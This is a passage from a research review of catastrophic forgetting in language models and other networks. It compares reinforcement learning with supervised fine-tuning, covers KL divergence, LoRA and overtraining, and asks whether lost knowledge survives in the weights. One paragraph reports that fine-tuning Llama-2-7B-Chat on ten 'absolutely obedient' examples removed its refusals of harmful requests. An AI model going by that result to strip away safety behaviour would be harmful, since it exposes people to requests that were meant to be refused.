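Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made a fairer comparison. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the step size and other settings, and compared the best retention each method achieved at every level of new-task performance. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and measured forgetting with six unrelated tests. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. The reward depended only on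 success, and the loss included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Old skills stayed nearly constant as the new one improved under reinforcement learning, but declined with every gain under supervised fine-tuning. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on other tasks. In chemistry and tool use, supervised models kept some of their old ability at first, then lost it rapidly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

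Shenfeld and colleagues traced earlier reports that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights to rounding. Many training runs store weights in a low-precision format in which very small changes vanish. With higher precision, performance was identical, but the changes were spread throughout the model. The models kept their old skills despite these changes and without training on any old data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that sharing weights makes catastrophic forgetting unavoidable.

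Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activity less than supervised training did, though both trained models reached similar accuracy on the new task. On Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task, the similarity between the original model's representations and the trained model's was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training.

### A predictor of forgetting

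Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method a model used. The best candidate was the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability, the divergence for that prompt is

Σ π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x)/π(y|x))

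summed over all answers and then averaged over prompts. It requires no data from old tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model knows how to do.

To test the idea thoroughly, they used a small network that had learned to classify 500 pictures of clothing and 500 handwritten digits. Any digit label with the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network on only the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Supervised training used one of two arbitrary labelings, such as calling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

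Across both methods, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of how much the hidden units' activity changed accounted for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence curve accounted for 71%.

For a direct test in the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the distribution of labels that was always correct but diverged least from the original network's answers. Supervised training on labels from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The outputs a network is trained on therefore matter more than whether the algorithm is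 supervised or reinforcement learning. But the ideal distribution beat reinforcement learning only in this small network, where it could be calculated.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across the small models, tasks and methods they tested, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Reinforcement learning always produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but of the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general knowledge, learning from a larger model's answers produced more divergence than learning from its own earlier answers (48 versus 39) but a smaller drop in performance (28.9 points versus 34.6). They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

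The divergence predicts forgetting well, but that doesn't make it the cause. In the small network, the training steps that increased the divergence most were also the most closely aligned with the direction that raises the loss on clothing. This connects the divergence to interference between gradients, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why moving further on one task should disrupt another.

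### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose a model gives four possible answers to a question. Answers A and B are correct, with probabilities of 40% and 20%. Answers C and D are wrong, with probabilities of 30% and 10%. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the model and reinforces the correct ones. If it discarded C and D and kept A and B in their original proportions, the model would answer A 67% of the time and B 33% of the time. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old would be log(1/0.6), or 0.51.

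A supervised data set might contain only answer B. Training on it pulls the model toward answering B every time. This is just as correct as the model's original mix of answers, but because that mix gave B a probability of only 0.2, the divergence from it is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Training has replaced the model's distribution of answers with the demonstrator's, although the task didn't require it.

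Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding a model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the distribution closest to the original that is never wrong. They also prove that repeating these steps leads to the fully correct model closest to the original, if each update fits the selected answers well enough and the set of possible models has a certain geometry. Neural networks generally lack that geometry, so the second proof helps explain a tendency but doesn't guarantee that any particular model will follow it.

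An experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates this account. They had the original model answer each question five times, kept the correct answers and trained the model on them. By this argument, these answers come from the closest possible target, yet training on them caused severe forgetting, including the 34.6-point loss. When the model instead wrote fresh answers before each pass through the data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting. This is probably because five answers are a poor sample of what the model might write. Repeated training on them pulls the model toward those particular texts, while fresh answers continue to reflect the range of what it would write.

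Chen and colleagues also simulated reinforcement learning and supervised training with bell curves in place of a language model. When a single curve had to move from old knowledge to new, both methods forgot most of the old. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old knowledge, while supervised training lost 0.64. When the model had one curve for the old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve and left the old one largely intact, while supervised training lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more like a language model, but it is weak evidence about shared weights because each curve has its own position and width, and the two share only the number that sets their relative size. Even with separate curves, reinforcement learning began to forget when the new target was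 far enough away.

### Negative examples and selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning over a longer sequence of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about pictures, one after another. Accuracy on the first set fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning, but only from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Final accuracy averaged 54.0% for supervised fine-tuning and 60.0% for GRPO, compared with 62.9% for supervised training on all seven sets together.

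The supervised runs used steps ten times as large, and Cho and colleagues showed how much step size alone can affect retention. The comparison is therefore less convincing than the one in *RL's Razor*, which varied the step size for both methods.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. Supervised training reduced this to 30.6% when the seven sets were used in sequence and to 33.2% when they were used together. Mixing the new tasks protects them from one another, but the mixture still leaves out the data behind the model's general abilities. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the score slightly from the original 47.5%, to 48.3%, but ReMax, another form of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 35.4%, so on-policy training doesn't always prevent large losses.

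Researchers disagree about the cause of the advantage. According to *RL's Razor*, Lai and colleagues originally credited negative examples. Reinforcement learning makes wrong answers less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning never shows the model any. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Uses wrong answers | Uses only correct answers |
|---|---|---|
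| Model's own current answers | GRPO | A simplified form of reinforcement learning |
| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

The two methods in the top row caused little forgetting and kept the model close to the original, while the two in the bottom row caused more forgetting and moved it further away. Wrong answers made little difference, which is strong evidence against this explanation.

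In a 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues propose selective updates instead. In GRPO, a model answers each question several times, and training weights each answer by

(r − r̄)/σ

where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for that question and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the rewards are identical and the question causes no update. Supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing toward the given answer even when the model already knows it or can't yet make sense of it.

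The evidence for this is indirect. Lai and colleagues show that training goes well on questions the model can sometimes answer and deteriorates on questions it never can, but this result is about learning, not forgetting. When they removed the questions the model could not answer at the start, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have fallen if those questions caused the forgetting, although the model also had only about half as much data. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with REINFORCE, an older method without this weighting, usually forgot little as well. REINFORCE also leaves the model unchanged when every answer earns zero reward, so their result rules out only part of the explanation.

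An explicit KL penalty is a more obvious candidate, since many reinforcement learning systems include one. *RL's Razor* used none. Lai and colleagues removed theirs with almost no effect on the seven tasks, but training became unstable and, in one format, the score on a test of whether the model imagines objects in pictures fell from 86.6% to 74.2%. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. On balance, the evidence suggests that the main cause is the use of fresh answers from the model itself.

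### Facts the model would never produce

On-policy training can reward a model only for answers it gives, so it can fail if the model never gives the right one. If the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, 64 attempts will include it for about one question in 16,000. Making that answer certain would also move the model far from the original, because it requires a divergence of at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8, compared with 0.51 in the example above.

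This may be why reinforcement learning did badly on one of Lai and colleagues' tasks, questions about medical images. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 62.2% with supervised fine-tuning but only to 41.3% with GRPO. GRPO's good retention may therefore be partly due to tasks that mostly drew on abilities the model already had.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, offer a way around the problem. Their method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an example of a good response, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. New information enters through the teacher's prompt, but the student still learns from its own text.

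Self-distillation works only if the example makes the model a good teacher without changing its outputs too much. In a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with examples. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher, which was the model shown examples, and 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. When the model learned tool use, chemistry and medical reasoning in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill as it added the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved to another.

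The test of new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which occurred after the model's training data ended. The original model answered none of the questions correctly.

| Training | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
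| No training, correct article supplied with each question | 91 | 100 |

Indirect questions required the model to use the facts in another way, such as to name countries that needed humanitarian aid that year. On-policy training can therefore teach a model new facts if something supplies them. However, this table measures learning, and the main evidence for retention comes from the three skills, which the model could already partly perform.

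The method also depends on how well the model uses examples. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. It worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, which requires very different text. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains.

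Related methods give the teacher other kinds of help. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that reveal a correct answer from those that provide feedback such as error messages, and cautions that self-distillation has its own failure modes. Success with one kind of help may not carry over to the others.

### Model size

In the 2022 study that showed the benefit of pretraining, Dyer, Lewkowycz and Ramasesh also found that larger pretrained networks forgot less, at sizes up to about 100 million parameters. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that Luo and colleagues later found that larger models forgot more, among language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

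The difference may depend partly on what researchers measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities and so could end with better ones, but at every size, high accuracy on chemistry required a substantial loss of general ability. This was true even of the 14-billion-parameter model, which surely has room for a narrow set of chemistry questions.

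### Longer pretraining

Pretraining on more text improves a model, but can also make it easier to damage by fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3 points lower on a test of following instructions and also did worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. It had fallen to about the level of a copy with half as much pretraining.

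Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and added random noise to their weights. The damage from a fixed amount of noise increased steadily with the length of pretraining. The content of a new task can't explain this, because the noise didn't involve one. The damage from fine-tuning with a fixed step size also increased with longer pretraining. Smaller steps could offset the greater sensitivity, but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

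A simplified model with two linear layers shows how longer pretraining can increase a network's error on the original data after fine-tuning. The model learns one feature at a time, and fine-tuning can change only features it has already learned. Suppose a feature's correct strength is 1 for the original data and 3 for the new task. If pretraining stops before the model learns this feature, its strength stays at 0 throughout fine-tuning, which contributes an error of (1 − 0)² = 1 on the original data. If pretraining continues until the model learns the feature, fine-tuning moves its strength to 3, and the error it contributes becomes (3 − 1)² = 4.

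Springer and colleagues did not see the reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the result doesn't show that larger models are immune. Marek and colleagues' work on an overtrained model suggested that a lack of spare capacity can cause a similar problem, but later results indicate that the step size during pretraining may also contribute.

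Developers usually reduce the step size toward the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that this leaves a model at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so a given change to the weights does more damage. In SmolLM, forgetting rose suddenly at exactly the stage where the developers had begun to reduce the step size. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a 60-million-parameter OLMo model, pretraining that favored flatter regions of the loss delayed the point at which further pretraining became harmful. Larger peak step sizes during pretraining also gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, which agrees with Marek and colleagues' results.

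### LoRA's mixed record

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, which seems to guarantee retention. For a layer with weight matrix W, it trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the added matrices have rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

While the low-rank update BA is in use, it changes the layer's response to an old input x by BAx. Its small rank limits how many directions in the input can cause a change, but not how large the change can be. The model may therefore answer old inputs incorrectly even though its original weights are intact.

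The experiments described earlier conflict. In tests by Lin and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, models forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though Gupta and colleagues' models also learned slightly less. In Marek and colleagues' test, the model learned less with LoRA and forgot more. None of these results shows that LoRA reduces forgetting when models learn the same amount with both methods.

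Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view in their survey, *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, reporting that forgetting falls substantially when each task has its own LoRA module or similar component. This is a different use of LoRA, because the system can switch modules so that training on later tasks doesn't change the modules for earlier ones. When successive tasks update the same module, they interfere again, and the survey describes penalties that developers add to limit this. The strongest case for LoRA therefore depends on keeping the tasks' weights separate, as in networks with frozen columns.

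### Forgetting in released models

Laboratory experiments often train a model on one narrow data set. To see what happens in practice, Harmon and colleagues compared released models with the versions their developers had started from. They used 12 public tests and covered almost 30 combinations of model and training.

They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, because knowing one president's name doesn't make up for forgetting another's. They also corrected for guessing. If a test has k options and accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, lucky guesses alone should produce apparent forgetting on a share of the questions equal to

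(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 3%. The correction assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer.

The table shows forgetting after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests. The numbers in parentheses give this loss as a share of the original model's score, after the same correction.

| Model family | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
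|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |

These losses are far from total, and many models gained in mathematics and logic. Larger models lost less, although the survey can't separate the effect of size from other differences in training. Some losses were bigger than the averages. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost 25 points out of a possible 79 on questions about sports and films.

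Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised training and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which appears to conflict with *RL's Razor*. But the released models differ in their data, starting points and amounts of training, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the training method as a controlled experiment can. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct forgot a good deal in many subjects, while Intellect-2 forgot almost nothing but had also barely improved.

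Some of the measured loss came from the form of the answers, because programming models sometimes put the right answer inside code, where the scoring program couldn't find it. But the survey may understate how easily models forget, because developers tend to release the versions that turned out well. Training on a broad mixture of subjects seemed to reduce forgetting, which was consistently high in models trained narrowly on programming problems.

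## Whether old knowledge is erased or only out of reach

A network that stops giving an answer it learned earlier may still hold the information in its weights. If it does, a lack of capacity in the shared weights can't explain why it stopped giving the answer.

Nobody can read a network's knowledge directly from its weights, so researchers use indirect tests. Each can give a positive result for another reason.

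| Test | Sign that old knowledge survives | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | The network recovers old material quickly | It has become better at learning such material |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier can identify old classes from the network's hidden activity | The same activity would also separate classes the network never learned |
| Layer reset | Restoring one layer's earlier weights restores old answers | The restored weights supply the missing information |
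| Prompt | A different prompt brings back an ability | The prompt itself teaches the task |
| Small edit | Removing a small part of the weight change restores old answers | The edit relies on a saved copy of the old weights |

### Savings in the addition network

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested relearning in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. They trained it for 40 passes on the ones facts and then 40 on the twos. By the end, it answered only 12.5% of the ones correctly. They then trained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which were new to it. It answered 86.3% of the ones correctly after three passes and 97.5% after five.

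The network did about as well on the threes over the first five passes, so these figures alone don't establish savings. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. An untrained network given both sets from the start learned them equally fast, so the ones were not simply easier.

Comparing the ones with the threes also helps to rule out general skill as the explanation. After 80 passes of addition training, the hidden units may suit any sum of two digits, which would speed up all further learning. But that should help the threes as much as the ones. The ones' remaining advantage suggests that the network kept a trace of them, although the trace made little difference at first.

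Later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow. Networks can also rank differently on retention than on relearning speed. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained networks on two kinds of handwritten digit, then on two others, then on the first two again. Networks trained with RMSProp, a relative of Adam, retained by far the most, but those trained with plain gradient descent had the largest speedup in relearning relative to their first attempt. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1% with every optimizer, and plain gradient descent again gave the largest speedup.

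Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. However, their relearning measure compares relearning with a first attempt that began from random weights. By the second attempt, the network had also learned a good deal about images in general, so faster relearning may reflect that general skill rather than retained knowledge of the old task.

### Facts that no skill can supply

Arbitrary facts make a cleaner test because a model can't work them out from general skill. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. A language model was trained on statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. Next it was trained to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy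 on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

At many points during training on the new people, Zheng and colleagues trained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. This model scored nearly 100% throughout the first 150 steps and still scored 96% at the end. It had kept almost all the facts but had stopped producing them in reply to questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

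This is the strongest evidence that performance can collapse while the stored facts stay nearly intact, but it comes from a favorable case. The model had learned the facts during long pretraining, and the first round of questions taught it only how to retrieve them. The new training could therefore cause the collapse by disrupting retrieval alone.

The safety example is less convincing evidence that old knowledge survives. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an absolutely obedient identity cut the share of harmful test requests it resisted from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought that share back to about 99%. But refusal is one general behavior, which ten examples might teach to a model that had never learned it. Ruling this out would take a comparison with a model that had no safety training.

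If the facts survive, protecting access to them should help. Freezing the input embeddings (the weights that turn each token into numbers) and the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the people learned earlier from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned the new ones. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Replaying examples the model generated itself raised it to only 19%, because fewer than a fifth of those examples were valid, distinct and matched to real old data. Marek and colleagues' success with this kind of replay therefore doesn't extend to every model and task.

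Researchers can also look for traces of old knowledge without retraining on the old material. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), a model memorized random sequences of words and then trained on news text. After about ten updates it could no longer recall the sequences. But it still gave them a higher probability than similar sequences it had never studied, which general skill can't explain.

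Attempts to erase knowledge on purpose show that how much survives depends on how the network lost it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks from which researchers tried to remove the ability to detect one logical clause. After two of the removal methods, further training could bring the ability back even when the new data didn't include the clause. After a third method, the ability was hard to restore by training on data that did include the clause.

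### Changes in different layers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, an early study of larger networks, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu looked for the layers where forgetting happens. They trained image classifiers on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with separate output units for each task. During the second task, activity barely changed in the layers nearest the input but changed a great deal in those nearest the output. Freezing the layers nearest the input hardly affected learning of the second task.

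The researchers then reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of training on the first task. Resetting the highest layers greatly improved accuracy on that task, but resetting the same number of low layers improved it much less. Replay and elastic weight consolidation both worked mainly by keeping the high layers stable.

The reset locates the damage in the upper layers, because the lower layers still supplied what the old upper layers needed. A large part of the shared network therefore served both tasks, and the tasks conflicted in the layers above it. The reset can't show that old knowledge survived in those upper layers, because their restored weights came from a saved copy.

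To test the hidden activity directly, researchers freeze the network, record the activity of its last hidden layer on labeled old examples, and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on those records. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a fall in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a fall in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting. On three image datasets, replaying a small store of old examples prevented deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting took a far larger store, and the gap between the two accuracies closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

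The output layer can go wrong even when the features beneath it remain good. One proposed explanation is that many different boundaries can separate a handful of stored examples perfectly, and most of those boundaries are wrong for the rest of the class. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, meaning loss of the features themselves. Networks trained from scratch did show it when they replayed few or no stored examples.

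A probe may also identify an old class accurately when the network retains no memory of it, because features that suit photographs in general may separate classes the network has never learned. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, without replay, old classes soon resembled unseen ones along the feature directions the network used to separate its current classes. Probe accuracy on an old class is good evidence of memory only if it exceeds the accuracy on a comparable class that the network was never trained on.

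A surviving signal may still fade with further training. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In an idealized model of late training, this multiplies the average remaining signal of an old class by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, half of the signal is gone after about 14,000 steps. Switching off weight decay might not help, because it also limits the growth of activity for the current classes, and that activity would otherwise obscure the old signal.

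### Prompts and hidden functions

Language models can be tested for old knowledge without changing their weights, because a prompt can include worked examples of the task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* to find the ten attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information between positions in the text, that most affected correct answers. The summed average activity of these ten heads, called a function vector, serves as a compact record of the task. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned models forget mainly because they activate the wrong functions, rather than because training has overwritten the right ones.

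Some scores recovered later in training. Llama-2-7B's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original level during a sequence of new tasks, then rose to 122% two tasks later, though a score above the original could include new learning. Putting worked examples in the prompt generally did not restore performance. After one sequence of classification tasks, the same model's average on four general tests had fallen by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 points with five. Fine-tuning had evidently also damaged the model's ability to use examples, so failure even with examples doesn't prove that the underlying ability is gone.

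### A shift shared by all the old facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how facts can disappear and return while a model trains only on new ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues pretrained a model on two groups of invented people. For each attribute, such as city, they split the possible answers into two halves and took group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other. They then trained the model on facts about 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

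Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first within its own half of the answers for 86% of those facts. The model had become biased toward the other half of the answers, rather than confusing the people in group A with one another.

A small model shows why. It represents each fact by an input

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

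where μ is a direction that all facts share, because sentences about people have a common form, and e is a random direction specific to one fact. The inner product of any two inputs is then about α. Each update for a new fact moves the hidden activity for every old fact by an amount proportional to α, as the first-order formula for interference predicts. When the new answers all lie in one half, these pushes point the same way and add up. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves, the pushes mostly canceled, and recall declined slowly without a collapse.

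The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales the hidden activity to a fixed size. Because the total size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the activity that identifies each fact. This helps at first, because for the new people that part still points to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift weakens correct answers, and training removes it for old facts too. Unlike the recovery seen in cyclic training, this recovery doesn't require a repeating order. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow final decline.

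The researchers tested the explanation in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, using facts it recalled 87% of the time. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then removed the strongest direction of the resulting change in each weight matrix of its main layers. This direction typically accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. The table gives recall in percent.

| New facts | Steps | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
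|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit also removes some new learning, but it does more than reverse part of the training. When the unedited model knew 66% of the facts about products, it recalled 72% of the old facts, compared with 79% for the edited model. This advantage is much smaller than the rise from 55% to 79% suggests.

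The model never recovered the old facts unaided when it learned about products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. In both cases the edited model ended below the original 87%, which is consistent with some lasting loss in addition to the reversible loss. Shared structure causes the collapse here, but mostly by shifting the old facts as a group rather than erasing them.

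### Output weights for words the new data lack

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) finds forgetting that is easy to prevent but hard to reverse. Han, Song and Park trained English-based and multilingual models on Korean text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. They traced much of the loss to output embeddings. Each token has an output embedding, a list of weights that the model multiplies by its final hidden activity to get that token's score.

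At every position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. A token that never appears in the new text is only ever pushed down. Each push is tiny, but Adam divides it by the typical size of that weight's gradient. For a steady gradient g, the step is approximately

α g/(|g| + ε)

where α is again the step size and ε is a small constant. With g = 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves 91% of a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.1%, while a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁴ still moves half a step.

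Freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, with no loss of new learning. Freezing the corresponding input weights had almost no effect. Raising ε for the output embeddings alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting across seven settings, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. This generally didn't reduce new learning, but in two of six runs with one of these models, forgetting fell only slightly and the model learned less Korean.

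Each output embedding scores only one token, so these are among the least shared weights in the model, and learning the Korean text required little change to them. This part of the forgetting comes from the loss function and the optimizer, not from a lack of capacity. But this doesn't explain all forgetting. When two Pythia models were trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary was familiar, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward networks prevented 28% and 40%, but also reduced new learning by 4% to 6%, as expected if old and new abilities use the same weights.

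The layers where intervention helps also vary between studies. Freezing the lowest layers helped Zheng and colleagues' model keep its facts, but when Han and colleagues froze those layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on Korean text, the model forgot more and learned less.

Repairing the output embeddings after training hardly worked. The researchers subtracted varying amounts of the drift that unused tokens had in common, which reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting across three settings. Editing earlier in training did not help much either. They attribute this to other changes in the same embeddings, which had compensated for the drift as it happened. When they removed those other changes and kept the common drift, forgetting rose to between 1.6 and 2.4 times its previous level.

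The failed repair shows that undoing one part of a change may not restore the old behavior once other weights have adapted to that change. The information may still be in the weights, because the edit tested only one way of recovering it. Palit and colleagues' success doesn't contradict this failure, because they edited the model's other layers rather than its output embeddings and measured recall of particular facts. Briefly retraining the Korean-trained models on some English text, then testing them on facts absent from that text, would better indicate how much they had kept.

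## Evidence from animals and people

A common argument against blaming shared weights compares networks with brains. Each memory depends on many synapses and each synapse contributes to many memories, yet people who learn Italian don't suddenly lose their French. If brains can store things in overlapping sets of synapses and still learn them one after another, overlap alone can't make forgetting catastrophic. The argument depends on the assumptions that animals and people retain old learning when new learning competes with it, and that brains share their storage the way networks share their weights.

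### Two lists of adjectives

McCloskey and Cohen copied a 1959 word-list study by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. McLaren (1993) describes the procedure in *APECS*. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they could supply every adjective. They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables until they got more than 90% right. When they went back to the original list, they recalled only about half of it. Control groups indicated that time alone did not explain the loss.

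*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares forgetting in people with forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's network. People forgot a substantial part of an old list while learning a new one, but they forgot it gradually and could still recall more than half of it when their learning of the new list had leveled off. The network had lost virtually all of the old list before it got any of the new one right.

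McLaren kept the same kind of network and changed its learning rule. For each pair, the new rule picks a hidden unit that responds only when the syllable and the signal for its list occur together. When the old answer would be wrong, the rule switches that unit off instead of unlearning its weights. After training on the two eight-pair lists in turn, the network answered every item on both correctly. When it learned each pair and never returned to it, the network still favored the right answer, though weakly. But this network retains more than people do, and it does so by giving each pair its own unit, which leaves little sharing between pairs.

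### Rats that learn when to expect food

Rats may come closer to catastrophic forgetting. André Ferrara, at the University of Liège, studied rats that pressed a lever for food, which arrived a fixed time after each trial began. Rats press fastest around the moment they expect the food, so the time of peak pressing shows the duration they have learned.

Some rats learned a 40-second wait, then an 8-second wait, then the 40-second wait again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if learning the shorter wait had erased their memory of the longer one.

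Other rats learned both waits together, with food arriving after either 8 or 40 seconds. They then trained on 40 seconds alone until their pressing had a single peak. When the food moved to 8 seconds, and later back to 40, these rats adjusted rapidly both times. Learning the waits together had a lasting benefit that learning them in sequence did not, much as joint training does in networks.

The evidence only suggests erasure. Lengthening an expected wait may be harder than shortening it, so equal speeds in the two directions could hide some savings. The rats also had no cue for which wait applied. For rats that had only known one wait at a time, the old wait was wrong once the food's timing changed, and they had no reason to remember it. Rats that had experienced both waits could learn that either was possible and choose between them.

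### A fast store and a slow store

McClelland and colleagues propose that people retain what they learn because two parts of the brain divide the work. They start from evidence on amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described H.M., a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby structures on both sides of the brain. H.M. could barely form new memories of events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories seemed intact.

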